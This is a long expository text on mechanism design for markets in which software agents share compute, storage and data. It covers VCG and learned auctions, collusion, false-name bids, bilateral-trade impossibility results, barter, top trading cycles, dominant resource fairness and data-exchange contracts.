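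The critical value has no simple formula, so the provider searches for it numerically by repeatedly halving the range between a value the network rejects and one it accepts, until the range is at most a millionth of a unit wide. The search uses arithmetic that tracks rounding errors. The provider charges the upper end of the final range, plus a tiny correction that increases with the job's duration and resource needs. Without the correction, rounding could make a larger request slightly cheaper than a smaller one. The guarantee holds for any network weights, provided the search succeeds.

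Dehghan and colleagues tested the mechanism on simulated streams of jobs. In one stream, a low-value job that uses one resource can block a high-value job that needs both that resource and its partner. The provider should accept the low-value job when the partner is busy, because the high-value job couldn't run anyway, and often reject it when the partner is free. The stream has two such pairs of resources, and a linear rule with one weight per resource cannot represent the right decisions for both. The new mechanism achieved 97.8 percent of an upper bound calculated with knowledge of every arrival, compared with 93.8 percent for an earlier strategy-proof linear learner and 89.0 percent for first come, first served.

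The advantage did not hold on every stream. The linear learner reached 99.2 percent on a simpler stream, and on another, a different monotone network scored 94.6 percent against the new mechanism's 91.2 percent. Training was much faster when the network copied the decisions of a hand-written rule instead of learning by trial and error. It reached 97.5 percent on the stream with paired resources after 261 seconds, compared with about six and a half hours for reinforcement learning. The hand-written rule need not be strategy-proof, because the provider discards it after training and uses only the monotone network and its prices.

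At its most exploitable point in training, a network without the constraints allowed a profitable lie in 43 percent of the situations that Dehghan and colleagues checked. A network that was monotone only in the reported value still allowed one in 29 percent of them. Even the full guarantee assumes that the provider can see when each job becomes available and that each agent trades once. An agent might get a lower price by holding its job back until the cluster is quiet, and the theorem doesn't cover that choice.

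### When the operator cannot find the best allocation

VCG needs the allocation with the highest total reported value. In a *combinatorial auction*, where agents report values for bundles of items, finding it is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Operators therefore use approximate methods and may be tempted to combine one with VCG payments.

This fails in the cluster example. The operator again ranks jobs by value per processor but now charges VCG payments, using the same ranking to work out what would have happened without each agent. If the agent with the small job reports honestly, it wins. Without it, the large job would have run and produced 40, so the agent pays 40 for something worth 20 to it. If it reports 15 instead, its offer drops to 3.75 per processor, the large job wins and the agent pays nothing, which raises its payoff from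 −20 to 0.

It also raises the total value from 20 to 40. Under VCG payments, whatever method the operator uses to choose the allocation, an agent's payoff equals the total value minus a fixed amount, where the total counts the agent's own true value and the others' reports. An agent therefore gains from a lie only when the lie leads the operator to an allocation with a higher total. But if several agents try to correct the operator at once, each has to guess what the others will report. Nisan and Ronen illustrate this with an auction that mistakenly picks the second-highest bidder and charges the third-highest bid. The highest bidder wants to drop to second place, the bidder it displaces then wants to drop as well, and the result depends on what each expects the others to do.

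An operator can avoid the problem by choosing a limited set of allocations in advance and always finding the best one in that set. The proof of strategy-proofness then applies within the set. For example, the operator might consider only allocations that give everything to one agent. The best of these is quick to find and, with n agents, achieves at least 1/n of the best possible total value. But if A wants only the first block and B wants only the second, one of them gets nothing even though nobody else wants its block.

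Nisan and Ronen prove that if a combinatorial auction uses VCG payments and stays truthful without full optimisation, it will sometimes fail to satisfy every agent even when no two want the same item. Apart from ties, the operator of such an auction must choose the best allocation from some limited set. If each agent wants exactly the bundle it would get in an allocation outside that set, the operator can't satisfy them all. For a broad class of problems where the operator assigns tasks at the lowest cost, such as routing a message through privately owned links, they show that a truthful but approximate VCG mechanism can produce results arbitrarily far from the optimum. Their theorems leave open whether randomised methods could do better.

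They propose a partial repair called a "second chance" mechanism. Each agent reports its type and may also submit an appeal, a procedure for suggesting different inputs to the operator's algorithm. The operator runs the algorithm on both the original reports and the suggested inputs, then picks the result that is best according to the original reports. The agent with the small job could honestly report 20 and suggest trying 15. The operator would find that trying 15 gives a total of 40 and let the large job run. An agent that knows of a useful lie can therefore submit it as a suggestion and still report honestly. It might still gain from a lie it hadn't thought of, so the guarantee depends on what agents know and is weaker than strategy-proofness. Audits with penalties are another way to repair approximate VCG.

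How often the problem arises depends on which services need which resources. *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* considers AI services that share underlying resources. If the sets of services that depend on any two resources are either nested or disjoint, a simple greedy method always finds the best allocation, so VCG remains truthful. When one pair of sets partly overlapped, the method missed the best allocation in 14.7 percent of simulated rounds under high load, and VCG was not truthful in those cases. An intermediary that bundled the services into simpler packages made the allocation exact again, but the market then admitted fewer jobs.

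### Learned auctions that are only nearly truthful

VCG is designed to maximise total value, but a seller of compute may want to maximise revenue. In 1981 Roger Myerson found the auction that maximises revenue from a single item. Nobody has a general solution for several items. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the optimal auction is unknown even with two items and two bidders. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to design auctions.

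The best-known system is RegretNet, introduced in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2017). It uses one network to compute the allocation from the bidders' reports and another to compute the payments. A bidder's *regret* is the most it could gain by lying when the others' reports stay fixed, so it is the smallest ε that works for that one combination of values. *ProportionNet* (2020) explains that RegretNet is trained on bids sampled from the distribution of values to maximise average payments while keeping average regret close to zero. If average regret were exactly zero, the auction would be strategy-proof, but training only makes it small.

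This guarantee has two gaps. Regret is averaged over sampled values, so it can be small even if an agent with unusual values could gain a lot by misreporting. The average may also rise if the agents' values come from a different distribution than the samples. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* bounds the difference between the measured and true averages in terms of the number of samples, but this doesn't limit what any particular agent could gain at the operator's expense.

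The measurement also depends on finding the most profitable lie. Checking every possible lie is impractical, because a bidder with 1,000 possible reports for each of ten items has 10³⁰ combinations. The software instead starts from some false reports and adjusts each in small steps toward a higher payoff, so it can stop at a lie that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

You and colleagues tested how much these searches miss. They first looked for the best lie about each item separately, then used those lies as starting points for a search over all the items together. The table gives their results for three bidders and ten items, where a bidder's value for each item is between 0 and 1.

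| Learned auction | Regret with its original test | Regret with the stronger search | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 5.54 |
| ALGnet | 0.0016 | 0.0047 | 5.55 |
| RegretFormer | 0.0052 | 0.3658 | 6.18 |

RegretNet's regret figure held up here and rose only slightly with five bidders. ALGnet's was about three times too low. RegretFormer, which comes from *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022), appeared to earn the most, but its regret was about 70 times higher than its original test had found. That test started from a single false report, while RegretNet's used 1,000. The revenue figures assume honest bidders, so RegretFormer's lead probably reflects prices that bidders could avoid by lying. With five bidders and ten items, the stronger search took just over an hour to match the result of one that took 217 hours. Even so, a search can only prove that regret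 is at least as high as the gain from the best lie it finds, because a better lie may exist.

Researchers still use RegretNet as a benchmark. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) trains a version with a tolerated regret of 0.0001. Others have moved to designs that are strategy-proof whatever the network learns. In *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026), a separate network for each bidder sets the prices on that bidder's menu using only the other bidders' values, so a bidder's report can't change its own prices. *MenuNet* (2026) uses menus to match participants with places under flexible quotas, and contrasts the resulting guarantee with the approximate one that comes from penalising regret. That difference probably matters more than a few percent of revenue to an operator whose agents will look for profitable lies.

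### Collusion

Strategy-proofness ensures that no agent gains by lying alone, but agents that lie together can still gain. In the sale of one block, suppose A pays B to withdraw. A still wins, but the highest rival report is now C's 4, so A pays 4 instead of 7. If A gives B 1.5 of the 3 credits saved, both are better off than with honest reports, at the operator's expense.

A mechanism is *group strategy-proof* if no group of agents can misreport together in a way that makes at least one member better off and none worse off. The second-price auction fails this test even without side payments, because B can withdraw, which saves A 3 credits and leaves B no worse off. A weaker version rules out only joint lies that make every member strictly better off. The second-price auction passes this version if side payments are impossible, since a bidder that still loses gains nothing. The weaker version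 gives little protection when agents can transfer credits to one another. *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* explicitly does not claim that its VCG market is group strategy-proof.

Collusion is also easy to sustain in a second-price auction. A can pay B not to bid and still report 10, because A's report doesn't set the price A pays. If B took the money and bid anyway, it would have to pay 10 to win a block it values at 7. In an auction where the winner pays its own bid, A has to lower its bid to profit from the agreement. If A bids just above 4, B can outbid it and get the block for less than 7. *Bidder collusion* (Marshall and Marx, 2006) shows that a cartel that cannot control its members' bids can eliminate competition among them in second-price auctions but not in first-price ones.

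With one block, the collusion costs the operator money but leaves the block with A. With two blocks, it can also lower the total value. If A and B report honestly, each pays 4, and their payoffs are 6 and 3. If B withdraws, the blocks go to A and C, and both are free because nobody else wants one. A's payoff rises to 10, which is more than the 9 that A and B had together, so A can compensate B for staying out. But C now has a block that was worth more to B, and the total value falls from 17 to 14.

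This example fits a general result in *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025). Under VCG, colluders never win more items by colluding, and the other bidders are no worse off. If the bidders' values are independent draws from the same distribution, collusion causes a substantial loss of total value only when the colluding group is large. In a market with many separate owners, the operator may therefore lose revenue while the allocation stays close to efficient. If one company runs half the agents, collusion among them could also make the allocation much less efficient.

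An operator can weaken the incentive to collude by announcing a price before it sees any reports. If the price is 6, B cannot make the block cheaper for A by withdrawing. But if every value were below 6, the block would go unused. Since both A and B are willing to pay 6, the operator also needs a way to choose between them. A fair lottery would produce an average total of 8.5 instead of 10.

No mechanism can prevent all collusion. *Exploiting Weak Supermodularity for Coalition-Proof Mechanisms* (2018) studies auctions in which sellers compete to supply something. It calls a mechanism coalition-proof if sellers that would lose with honest bids cannot profit by colluding and nobody can profit by bidding under several identities. This limited standard does not cover all the sellers raising their prices together, which the paper says no mechanism can eliminate.

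### False identities

An agent doesn't need a partner to manipulate the payments if it can pretend to be several agents. This is a risk with software because an owner can copy a program and register each copy separately. Economists studied the same manipulation when online auctions became common, since a bidder could easily open several email accounts.

Suppose the operator sells two blocks with VCG. Agent X needs both for its job, so it values the pair at 10 and a single block at nothing. Agent Y values each block at 4, so the pair is worth 8 to it. If both agents report honestly, X wins the pair, pays 8 and has a payoff of 2.

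Now Y enters as two agents, Y1 and Y2, and each reports a value of 9 for one block. Their reported total of 18 beats X's 10, so they get the blocks. The operator charges Y1 the value that the others lose because of it. The others would have a total of 10 without Y1, because X would win, but they have only Y2's reported 9 with it. Y1 therefore pays 1 credit, and so does Y2. Y pays 2 credits in total for blocks worth 8 to it, which gives it a payoff of 6. Because X valued the blocks more, the total value falls from 10 to 8.

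VCG still sets each identity's price from the others' reports, but Y now controls two of the identities. Each identity's exaggeration lowers the other's price but not its own. If Y1 reported 9 while Y2 reported 4, Y1 would still pay 10 − 4 = 6 for a block worth 4. Two separate agents that each wanted one block at a value of 4 could collude in the same way, but false identities let one owner do it without an agreement.

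Y can gain by splitting without exaggerating its value. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* gives an example that amounts to lowering X's value for the pair to 5. If Y reports honestly as one agent, it wins and pays 5. If it splits into two agents that each report 4, each pays 5 − 4 = 1, for a total of 2. The blocks still go to the right owner, but the operator loses 3 credits and would see nothing suspicious in the reported values.

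A mechanism is *false-name-proof* if an agent never gains by using more than one identity. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2004), in *The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions*, show that VCG no longer guarantees that truthful reporting is best once agents can use several identities. They also prove that no combinatorial auction can be false-name-proof, always allocate efficiently, and guarantee that honest agents don't lose by taking part, so an operator that cannot verify identities must give up at least one of these properties.

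This problem doesn't arise with a single block, because a second identity only adds another report, which may raise the price but cannot lower it. With several items, *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* proves that an agent never gains by splitting into several identities under VCG if the combined valuation of the other agents has diminishing returns, meaning that an extra item adds no more value to a large bundle than to a small one. X breaks this condition because its first block adds nothing and its second adds 10. Diminishing returns for each agent separately are not enough, since their combined valuation can still lack them. A stronger condition that does suffice is that every agent treats the items as substitutes, so that raising the price of one never reduces its demand for another. Jobs that need processors, memory and data together usually don't satisfy this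 condition.

When items are complements, the operator can refuse to sell them separately and auction them as one bundle at the second price. X then beats Y by 10 to 8, and extra identities don't help Y. But if Y is replaced by two separate owners that each value one block at 6, the best total value is 12, and selling the pair to X produces only 10. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) proposes the more flexible LDS protocol, which keeps truth a best report even when agents can use several identities. It doesn't guarantee efficiency, but in simulations it could achieve a higher total value than always selling one bundle.

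In the example, a buyer using one identity would have to pay X's full 10 for the two blocks, but with two identities it can get them for 1 each. A false-name-proof rule cannot let an agent buy the parts separately for less than it would pay for the whole. *Characterizing False-name-proof Allocation Rules in Combinatorial Auctions* (Todo, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2009) gives a condition, called subadditivity, that identifies exactly which allocation rules can be false-name-proof with suitable payments. A designer can therefore check the allocation rule before choosing the payments.

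Even a false-name-proof mechanism can fail if agents are allowed to withdraw bids. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) examines an agent that enters under several identities, waits for the allocation and payments, and then withdraws the identities it no longer wants. Ucom's defaults in the Australian licence auction had a similar effect. The operator could make this attack more costly by holding every identity to its report, for instance by requiring a deposit from each. It could also require agents to prove which owner they act for and treat all of an owner's agents as one bidder. It could then keep the efficient VCG allocation, but the guarantee of truthful reporting would depend on how well it could verify ownership.

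## Trade between agents that already own the resources

An operator that owns a resource can give it to the agent that values it most and keep the payment. When agents trade with each other, the seller has to give up something it values. Suppose a seller values its block of compute at 0.3 credits and a buyer values it at 0.8, so a trade would raise the total value by 0.5. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule charges each agent the loss its presence causes the others. The buyer pays 0.3 because the seller loses a block it values at that amount, and the seller receives 0.8 because its presence brings the buyer that much value. Both agents do best by reporting honestly, and each gains 0.5. But the operator collects 0.3 and pays out 0.8, so it has to cover the remaining 0.5 itself.

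### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that no other rule solves this problem in general. Their theorem concerns one buyer, one seller and one indivisible item. Each agent knows its own value and treats the other's as a random draw from a known distribution. The two values are independent, each can fall anywhere in some interval, and the two intervals overlap. Both agents care about credits and are risk-neutral. Under these assumptions, no mechanism can be Bayesian incentive compatible, individually rational and efficient unless an outsider subsidises the trade. Individual rationality here means only that an agent that knows its own value does not expect to lose by taking part. The result also holds for stronger forms of truthfulness and voluntary participation, because they imply these weak ones.

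A buyer with a value of 0.61 could report 0.60. It would then trade as often and pay as much as an honest buyer with a value of 0.60, but each trade would be worth 0.01 more to it. To keep it honest, the operator must give it an expected payoff that exceeds the other buyer's by at least 0.01 times the probability that a buyer reporting 0.60 trades. A buyer's expected payoff therefore has to rise with its value, at a rate equal to the probability that it trades.

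If both values are equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1 and trade is efficient, a buyer with value v trades with probability v, the chance that the seller's value is lower. The buyer's expected payoff must therefore be at least v²/2, which averages 1/6. A seller with value s trades with probability 1 − s and needs an expected payoff of at least (1 − s)²/2, which also averages 1/6. Together the two agents need at least 1/3 on average, but efficient trade creates only 1/6, so somebody else has to supply the other 1/6. VCG requires exactly this subsidy, because its deficit always equals the gain from the trade.

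For other distributions, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the smallest sufficient subsidy is the integral of F(t)·(1 − G(t)) over the range where the intervals overlap. F(t) is the probability that the seller's value is below t, and G(t) is the probability that the buyer's value is below t.

The problem can disappear if the intervals don't overlap. If the seller's value never exceeds 0.4 and the buyer's is never below 0.6, both will always accept a price of 0.5. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) describes the theorem as applying when the gains from trade are uncertain. Gaps within the intervals can also help. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, so a price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade and no others. But if every value in two overlapping intervals is possible, however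 unlikely, the impossibility returns. The impossibility also depends on the values being independent. When one agent's value helps predict the other's, an operator can sometimes use side bets on the other's report to reduce the payments needed to make agents report honestly.

The revelation principle extends the theorem to every form of bargaining. The theorem therefore applies even to two language models haggling in plain English, if each can walk away and each responds as well as possible to the other.

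### What a buyer and a seller can still achieve

Since efficient trade is impossible, the operator must give up some worthwhile trades, and it loses least by giving up those with small gains. When values are uniformly distributed, the best feasible rule allows trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The average gain under this rule is 9/64, about 84 percent of the possible 1/6.

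A simple procedure achieves this. The buyer and the seller each propose a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium in which a buyer with value v proposes 2v/3 + 1/12 and a seller with value s proposes 2s/3 + 1/4. With values of 0.8 and 0.3, they propose about 0.62 and 0.45 and trade at about 0.53. If the seller's value is 0.7 instead, the seller proposes about 0.72 and they don't trade, even though trading would have produced a gain of 0.1.

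The operator could ask for the true values and calculate these proposals itself, which would make honesty a Bayesian equilibrium. But the rule wouldn't be strategy-proof, because a buyer with a value of 0.8 that knows the seller will report 0.3 could lower its price to 0.45 by reporting 0.55.

Strategy-proofness requires a cruder rule, because an agent's report must not affect the price that agent faces. If the budget balances, the buyer pays exactly what the seller receives, so the price cannot depend on either report. Kang and Vondrák (2019), in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, credit Hagerty and Rogerson (1987) with proving that strategy-proof, budget-balanced mechanisms must essentially set a price in advance and let each agent accept or refuse it.

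With uniform values, a fixed price of 1/2 produces an average gain of 1/8, which is 75 percent of the possible total. This is about 9 percentage points less than the best Bayesian rule achieves, but the fixed price is strategy-proof, so the agents no longer need correct beliefs about each other. Kang and Vondrák prove that when both values come from the same distribution, the best fixed price is its mean, which always achieves at least half of the possible gain. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) gives the same guarantee when the distributions differ, as long as the seller's median value is below the buyer's.

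An operator that knows only a rough average of past values could use such a price straight away. But the guarantee holds only on average. A fixed price of 0.5 would always block a trade between a buyer that values the resource at 0.9 and a seller that values it at 0.6.

### Markets with several buyers and sellers

With more traders, the operator can use the reports of agents that don't trade to set the price for those that do. *A dominant strategy double auction* (McAfee, 1992) applies this idea to a market where both buyers and sellers report their values.

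Suppose three buyers value a block at 10, 7 and 4, and three sellers value their blocks at 1, 3 and 6. The operator pairs the highest buyer with the lowest seller, and so on. The first two pairs should trade, but the third should not, because 4 is less than 6. The operator sets the price at the midpoint of the third pair's values, which is 5. The buyers at 10 and 7 will pay that price and the sellers at 1 and 3 will accept it, so both pairs trade and the budget balances.

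The price may fall outside the range that the last trading pair would accept. If the third seller's value is 12 instead of 6, the midpoint is 8, which the buyer at 7 won't pay. The operator then cancels the trade between that buyer and the seller at 3, and uses their reports as prices for everybody else, so the buyer at 10 pays 7 and the seller at 1 receives 3. Honest reporting is still best for all six agents, but the total gain falls from 13 to 9, and the operator keeps 4 of the 9.

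The operator cancels at most one trade, always the least valuable one. McAfee shows that the resulting inefficiency shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of traders. The money left with the operator can be a bigger problem. In *SBBA*, Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann (2016) point out that this money is sometimes almost all of the gain from trade, and they propose a version in which buyers pay exactly what sellers receive.

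McAfee's auction also limits each agent to one unit. *MUDA* (Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann) extends truthful double auctions to agents that trade several units, provided each extra unit is worth no more to an agent than the one before. An agent doesn't meet this condition if its job needs eight processors and seven are worth nothing to it.

### The expected-externality rule

An operator can achieve full efficiency and a balanced budget if it settles for Bayesian incentive compatibility and can make agents take part. Kenneth Arrow found a rule that does this, as did d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet in *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (1979). Under VCG, an agent's payment reflects how its report affects the others given their actual reports. The *expected-externality rule* instead uses the average effect over all the values the others might have. This average depends only on the agent's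 own report, so the other agents can pay or receive the money without their own incentives changing.

Suppose the buyer's and seller's values for the block are each uniform from 0 to 1. A buyer that reports v gets the block whenever the seller's value is below v. The seller loses v²/2 on average from this, so the buyer pays it that amount. A seller that reports s gives the buyer an average benefit of (1 − s²)/2, which the buyer also pays. The seller returns a fixed 1/4 so that the two share the gains equally on average. The buyer's total payment is 1/4 + (v² − s²)/2, whether or not the block changes hands. If v is 0.8 and s is 0.3, the buyer pays 0.525.

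If a buyer with value v reports r and the seller is honest, the buyer's expected payoff is vr − r²/2 − 1/12, which is largest at r = v. The same calculation works for the seller, so honesty is a Bayesian equilibrium. In that equilibrium, every worthwhile trade takes place and no money enters or leaves the mechanism.

However, an honest buyer's expected payoff is v²/2 − 1/12, which is negative if v is below about 0.41. A buyer with a value of 0.2 seldom trades but pays about 0.10 on average, so it would prefer to stay out. So would a seller with a value above about 0.59. Changing the fixed sum of 1/4 would help one side and hurt the other. Myerson and Satterthwaite say they added individual rationality to their own analysis because of this weakness.

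The operator can avoid this problem by enrolling agents before they know what jobs they will have. Each agent then expects to gain 1/12 on average, so it has a reason to join. The operator must be able to hold agents to the agreement once they learn their values, and it must know the correct distribution of those values.

Joint ownership also makes voluntary participation easier. Suppose two agents each have a right to half of a night on a cluster, and half a night is worth half as much as a whole one. Their values for the whole night are again uniform from 0 to 1. The agent with the higher report gets the whole night and pays the other a third of what it reported. If the other agent is honest, an agent with value v that reports r expects

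(v − r/3)·r + (1 − r²)/6.

This is largest at r = v, where it equals v²/2 + 1/6. Staying out would leave the agent with v/2, which is at least 1/24 lower. The rule is therefore efficient, budget balanced, individually rational and Bayesian incentive compatible. Under sole ownership, the seller gains by overstating its value and the buyer by understating its own. Here neither agent knows beforehand whether it will buy or sell, so each has less reason to misreport. An operator that can choose how to divide ownership at the start may therefore find later trades much easier to arrange.

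### Barter at market-clearing prices

Agents that have no common currency, or have no use for credits, can still swap resources. An operator might ask them for their preferences and calculate the prices at which supply equals demand. Suppose A owns one unit of compute and B owns one unit of storage. Each has a utility of √(compute × storage), so neither gets any utility from its own resource alone.

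The operator asks each agent how much weight it puts on compute. An agent with weight w has a utility of compute^w × storage^(1−w). At any prices, it spends a share w of its wealth on compute and the rest on storage. The true weight is 0.5 for both agents.

Suppose storage costs 1 and compute costs p, so A's wealth is p and B's is 1. If A reports a weight of a and B is honest, A asks for a units of compute and B asks for 0.5/p. Their requests add up to the one available unit when a + 0.5/p = 1, which gives p = 0.5/(1 − a). A spends the remaining (1 − a)·p of its wealth on storage, which buys 0.5 units for any a. By claiming to need more compute, A keeps more of it and still gets half of the storage, because the compute it sells becomes more expensive.

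| Reports | Price of compute | A gets | B gets | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 1 | 0.5 compute, 0.5 storage | 0.5 compute, 0.5 storage | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A claims a compute weight of 0.9 | 5 | 0.9 compute, 0.5 storage | 0.1 compute, 0.5 storage | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| B also claims a storage weight of 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 compute, 0.1 storage | 0.1 compute, 0.9 storage | 0.30 | 0.30 |

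In general, if B reports a storage weight of b, A's utility is √(a(1 − b)). This rises with a whatever b is, so A should exaggerate, and so should B. If both claim 0.9, each gets a utility of 0.30, instead of the 0.50 they would each get by reporting honestly.

The outcome is wasteful even when only A lies. If A had 0.7 of each resource and B had 0.3 of each, their utilities would be 0.7 and 0.3, so both would be better off than in the second row.

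### Hurwicz's impossibility result

Leonid Hurwicz proved in 1972 that when two agents trade, no strategy-proof rule always leads to an efficient allocation that leaves each agent at least as well off as it was with its own resources. Without a common unit of value, an allocation is efficient if no other allocation is better for one agent and no worse for the other.

The example with A and B shows why. If both are honest, every efficient allocation gives A equal amounts of compute and storage, say x of each, and gives B 1 − x of each. Their utilities are x and 1 − x, so one of them gets 0.5 or less. Suppose it is A.

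A can claim that a unit of storage is worth only 0.2 units of compute to it, no matter how much of each it holds. The operator has to treat the claim as true. Efficiency then requires B to hold five times as much storage as compute, because B's willingness to swap matches A's claimed rate only at that ratio. Individual rationality requires that A not lose according to its claimed preferences. If B ends up with c units of compute and 5c of storage, A has given up c units of compute and received 1 − 5c units of storage. So 0.2·(1 − 5c) must be at least c, which means c can be at most 0.1. A therefore gets at least 0.9 units of compute and 0.5 of storage, and its true utility is at least 0.67.

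If B is the agent with 0.5 or less, it can make the same claim with compute and storage swapped. So under any efficient and individually rational rule, one of the two agents gains by lying when the other is honest.

### Trading in fixed proportions

Strategy-proof barter is possible if the operator fixes the exchange rate beforehand. Suppose A and B can swap compute for storage only at a one-for-one rate. Each says how much it wants to swap, and the operator carries out the smaller amount. Honest agents both ask for 0.5 and end up with half of each resource. If A asks for only 0.1, it keeps 0.9 units of compute but gets only 0.1 of storage, so its utility falls to 0.30. If A asks for more than 0.5, B's request still limits the swap to 0.5.

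But the rate cannot adjust to what the agents want. If A's true compute weight is 0.9, it will swap only 0.1 units, which leaves B with 0.1 units of compute and 0.9 of storage. Both would then gain from another small swap at three units of storage for one of compute, but the rule forbids it. If the operator allowed such swaps based on the agents' reports, A would again have a reason to exaggerate its need for compute.

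Jackson and Barbera (1995), in *Strategy-Proof Exchange*, show that this limitation holds for exchange among any finite number of agents. Every strategy-proof rule amounts to trading in a finite number of proportions set in advance. With more agents, the rule can include more proportions, but it remains inefficient even as the number of agents grows without limit.

Market-clearing prices work much better in a large market, although they are never quite strategy-proof. Suppose there are 100 agents like A and 100 like B, and all report honestly except one that owns compute. That agent does best by claiming a weight of about 0.5025 instead of 0.5, which raises its utility by about 0.000006. If it claimed 0.9, its utility would fall to 0.30, because its report would hardly affect the price. An operator that accepts a tiny ε can therefore get nearly efficient exchange in a large market, provided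 the agents act separately.

### Swapping whole items

Exchange is much easier when each agent owns one indivisible item and wants one. In 1974, Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf published a method for this case called *top trading cycles*, which they credited to David Gale. Each agent ranks all the items, including its own, and points to the owner of its favorite item. At least one group of agents must then form a cycle. Each agent in a cycle receives its favorite item and leaves. The others point to the owners of their favorites among the remaining items, and the process repeats until no agents are left.

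Suppose A has a slot on a cluster on Monday, B has one on Tuesday and C has one on Wednesday. They rank the slots as follows:

- A prefers Wednesday, then Tuesday, then Monday.
- B prefers Monday, then Wednesday, then Tuesday.
- C prefers Wednesday, then Monday, then Tuesday.

At first, A points to C, B points to A, and C points to itself. C forms a cycle alone, so it keeps Wednesday and leaves. A now points to B, and B still points to A, so they swap. A gets Tuesday and B gets Monday.

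A got its second choice and lost nothing by asking for Wednesday first. B kept pointing to A for as long as A was there, so A could still get Tuesday after trying for Wednesday. The rule is strategy-proof in general for the same reason. If a chain of agents leads to A, none of them can leave before A does, so an item that A could have had by pointing to it earlier is still available later. A also cannot break up a cycle that doesn't include it.

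The resulting allocation is efficient, and no agent ends up with an item it likes less than the one it started with. If no agent ranks two items equally, this is the only strategy-proof rule with both properties. Hurwicz's result doesn't apply because each agent trades exactly one item for another, so there is no exchange rate to manipulate. The method suits compute slots of equal length, but the difficulties of barter return when an agent owns several slots and wants a particular combination.

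### Shared pools without money

Owners can also put their machines into a common pool and let an operator divide it. Ali Ghodsi and colleagues proposed *dominant resource fairness* for this purpose in 2011. Each agent reports how much of every resource one of its tasks needs. An agent's dominant resource is the one for which it uses the largest fraction of the pool's supply. The operator gives every agent enough resources to run as many tasks as possible while keeping the agents' shares of their dominant resources equal.

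Suppose A and B each contribute 6 processors and 6 gigabytes of memory. Each of A's tasks needs 1 processor and 2 gigabytes, and each of B's needs 2 processors and 1 gigabyte. The operator can run four tasks for each agent, which uses the whole pool of 12 processors and 12 gigabytes. A gets two thirds of the memory and B gets two thirds of the processors. Each agent could have run only three tasks on its own machines.

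If A claims that each of its tasks needs 3 gigabytes, the operator still gives it 8 gigabytes but only about 2.7 processors, so A can run about 2.7 tasks instead of 4. If A claims that each task needs 2 processors, it gets 6 processors and 6 gigabytes and runs 3 tasks. Ghodsi and colleagues proved that no such lie helps an agent, and that no agent does worse than with an equal share of the pool.

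The proof relies on tasks using resources in fixed proportions, and the guarantee fails if agents can substitute one resource for another. In the barter example, A gained from having 0.9 units of compute and 0.5 of storage, but an agent with fixed proportions would have no use for the extra compute. The operator also doesn't learn how much a task is worth, so it treats urgent and trivial work alike. And it must know who owns each account, because if A registered as two agents in the example, A would get 4.8 tasks in total and B would fall to 2.4 tasks.

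When agents need only a certain amount of one resource, the operator can protect the pool with a cap. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani, 2026) studies an operator that visits agents one after another, with no payments. Only the agent knows how much it needs. Its utility rises by one for each unit up to that amount and falls by α for each unit beyond it. Before each visit, the operator announces how the agent's allocation will depend on its report.

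Under a cap rule, an agent gets what it asks for up to a limit. An honest agent gets exactly what it needs if that is below the limit, and otherwise gets the most that any agent can have. Salamat and colleagues show that every truthful rule without randomness has a similar structure. The operator chooses a set of possible amounts, and each agent receives the one it likes best. For example, if the possible amounts are 0.2 and 0.6 and α is 1, an agent that needs less than 0.4 gets 0.2, and one that needs more gets 0.6.

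Their operator wants every agent to have a large enough share of its need met. With two agents, a cap is the best truthful rule for the first agent if α is small enough. The threshold depends on the distribution of needs and is 1 if larger needs are at least as likely as smaller ones. When excess hurts the agents more, rules with gaps between the possible amounts can do better. In simulations, the operator lost relatively little by requiring truthfulness, compared with what it could lose by taking strategic reports at face value.

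These results depend on agents disliking having more than they need. That is plausible for a clinic that must store surplus masks. But an AI agent that can resell spare compute, or use it to search longer for a better answer, always gains from reporting a higher need until it reaches the cap. The cap still protects the pool, but the operator no longer learns what the agent needs. An operator that expects to deal with the same agents repeatedly could instead give them an artificial currency to spend on their requests.

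### Exchanging data

An agent can share data and still keep its own copy, which it cannot do with compute. The cost is in collecting the data, so if every agent had to share everything, each would prefer to let the others collect it. *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 2026) proposes a contract under which each pair of agents swaps samples one for one, without payment, up to the size of the smaller collection.

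In one example, each sample costs 1 to collect. A gains 100 if it ends up with at least 10 samples, and B gains 20 if it ends up with at least 8. The operator asks each agent how much data it would want to have before it stopped collecting, given different numbers of agents matching each sample it collects. The operator then finds the agent that would stop first if everyone exchanged data, fixes that agent's amount, and repeats this with the others.

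B would stop first, at 8 samples, so the operator tells it to collect 4 and get 4 from A. A gets 4 from B and collects 6 to reach 10. Their payoffs are 94 and 16. Hakim and colleagues prove that no other collection amounts under the one-for-one contract would make one agent better off without making another worse off.

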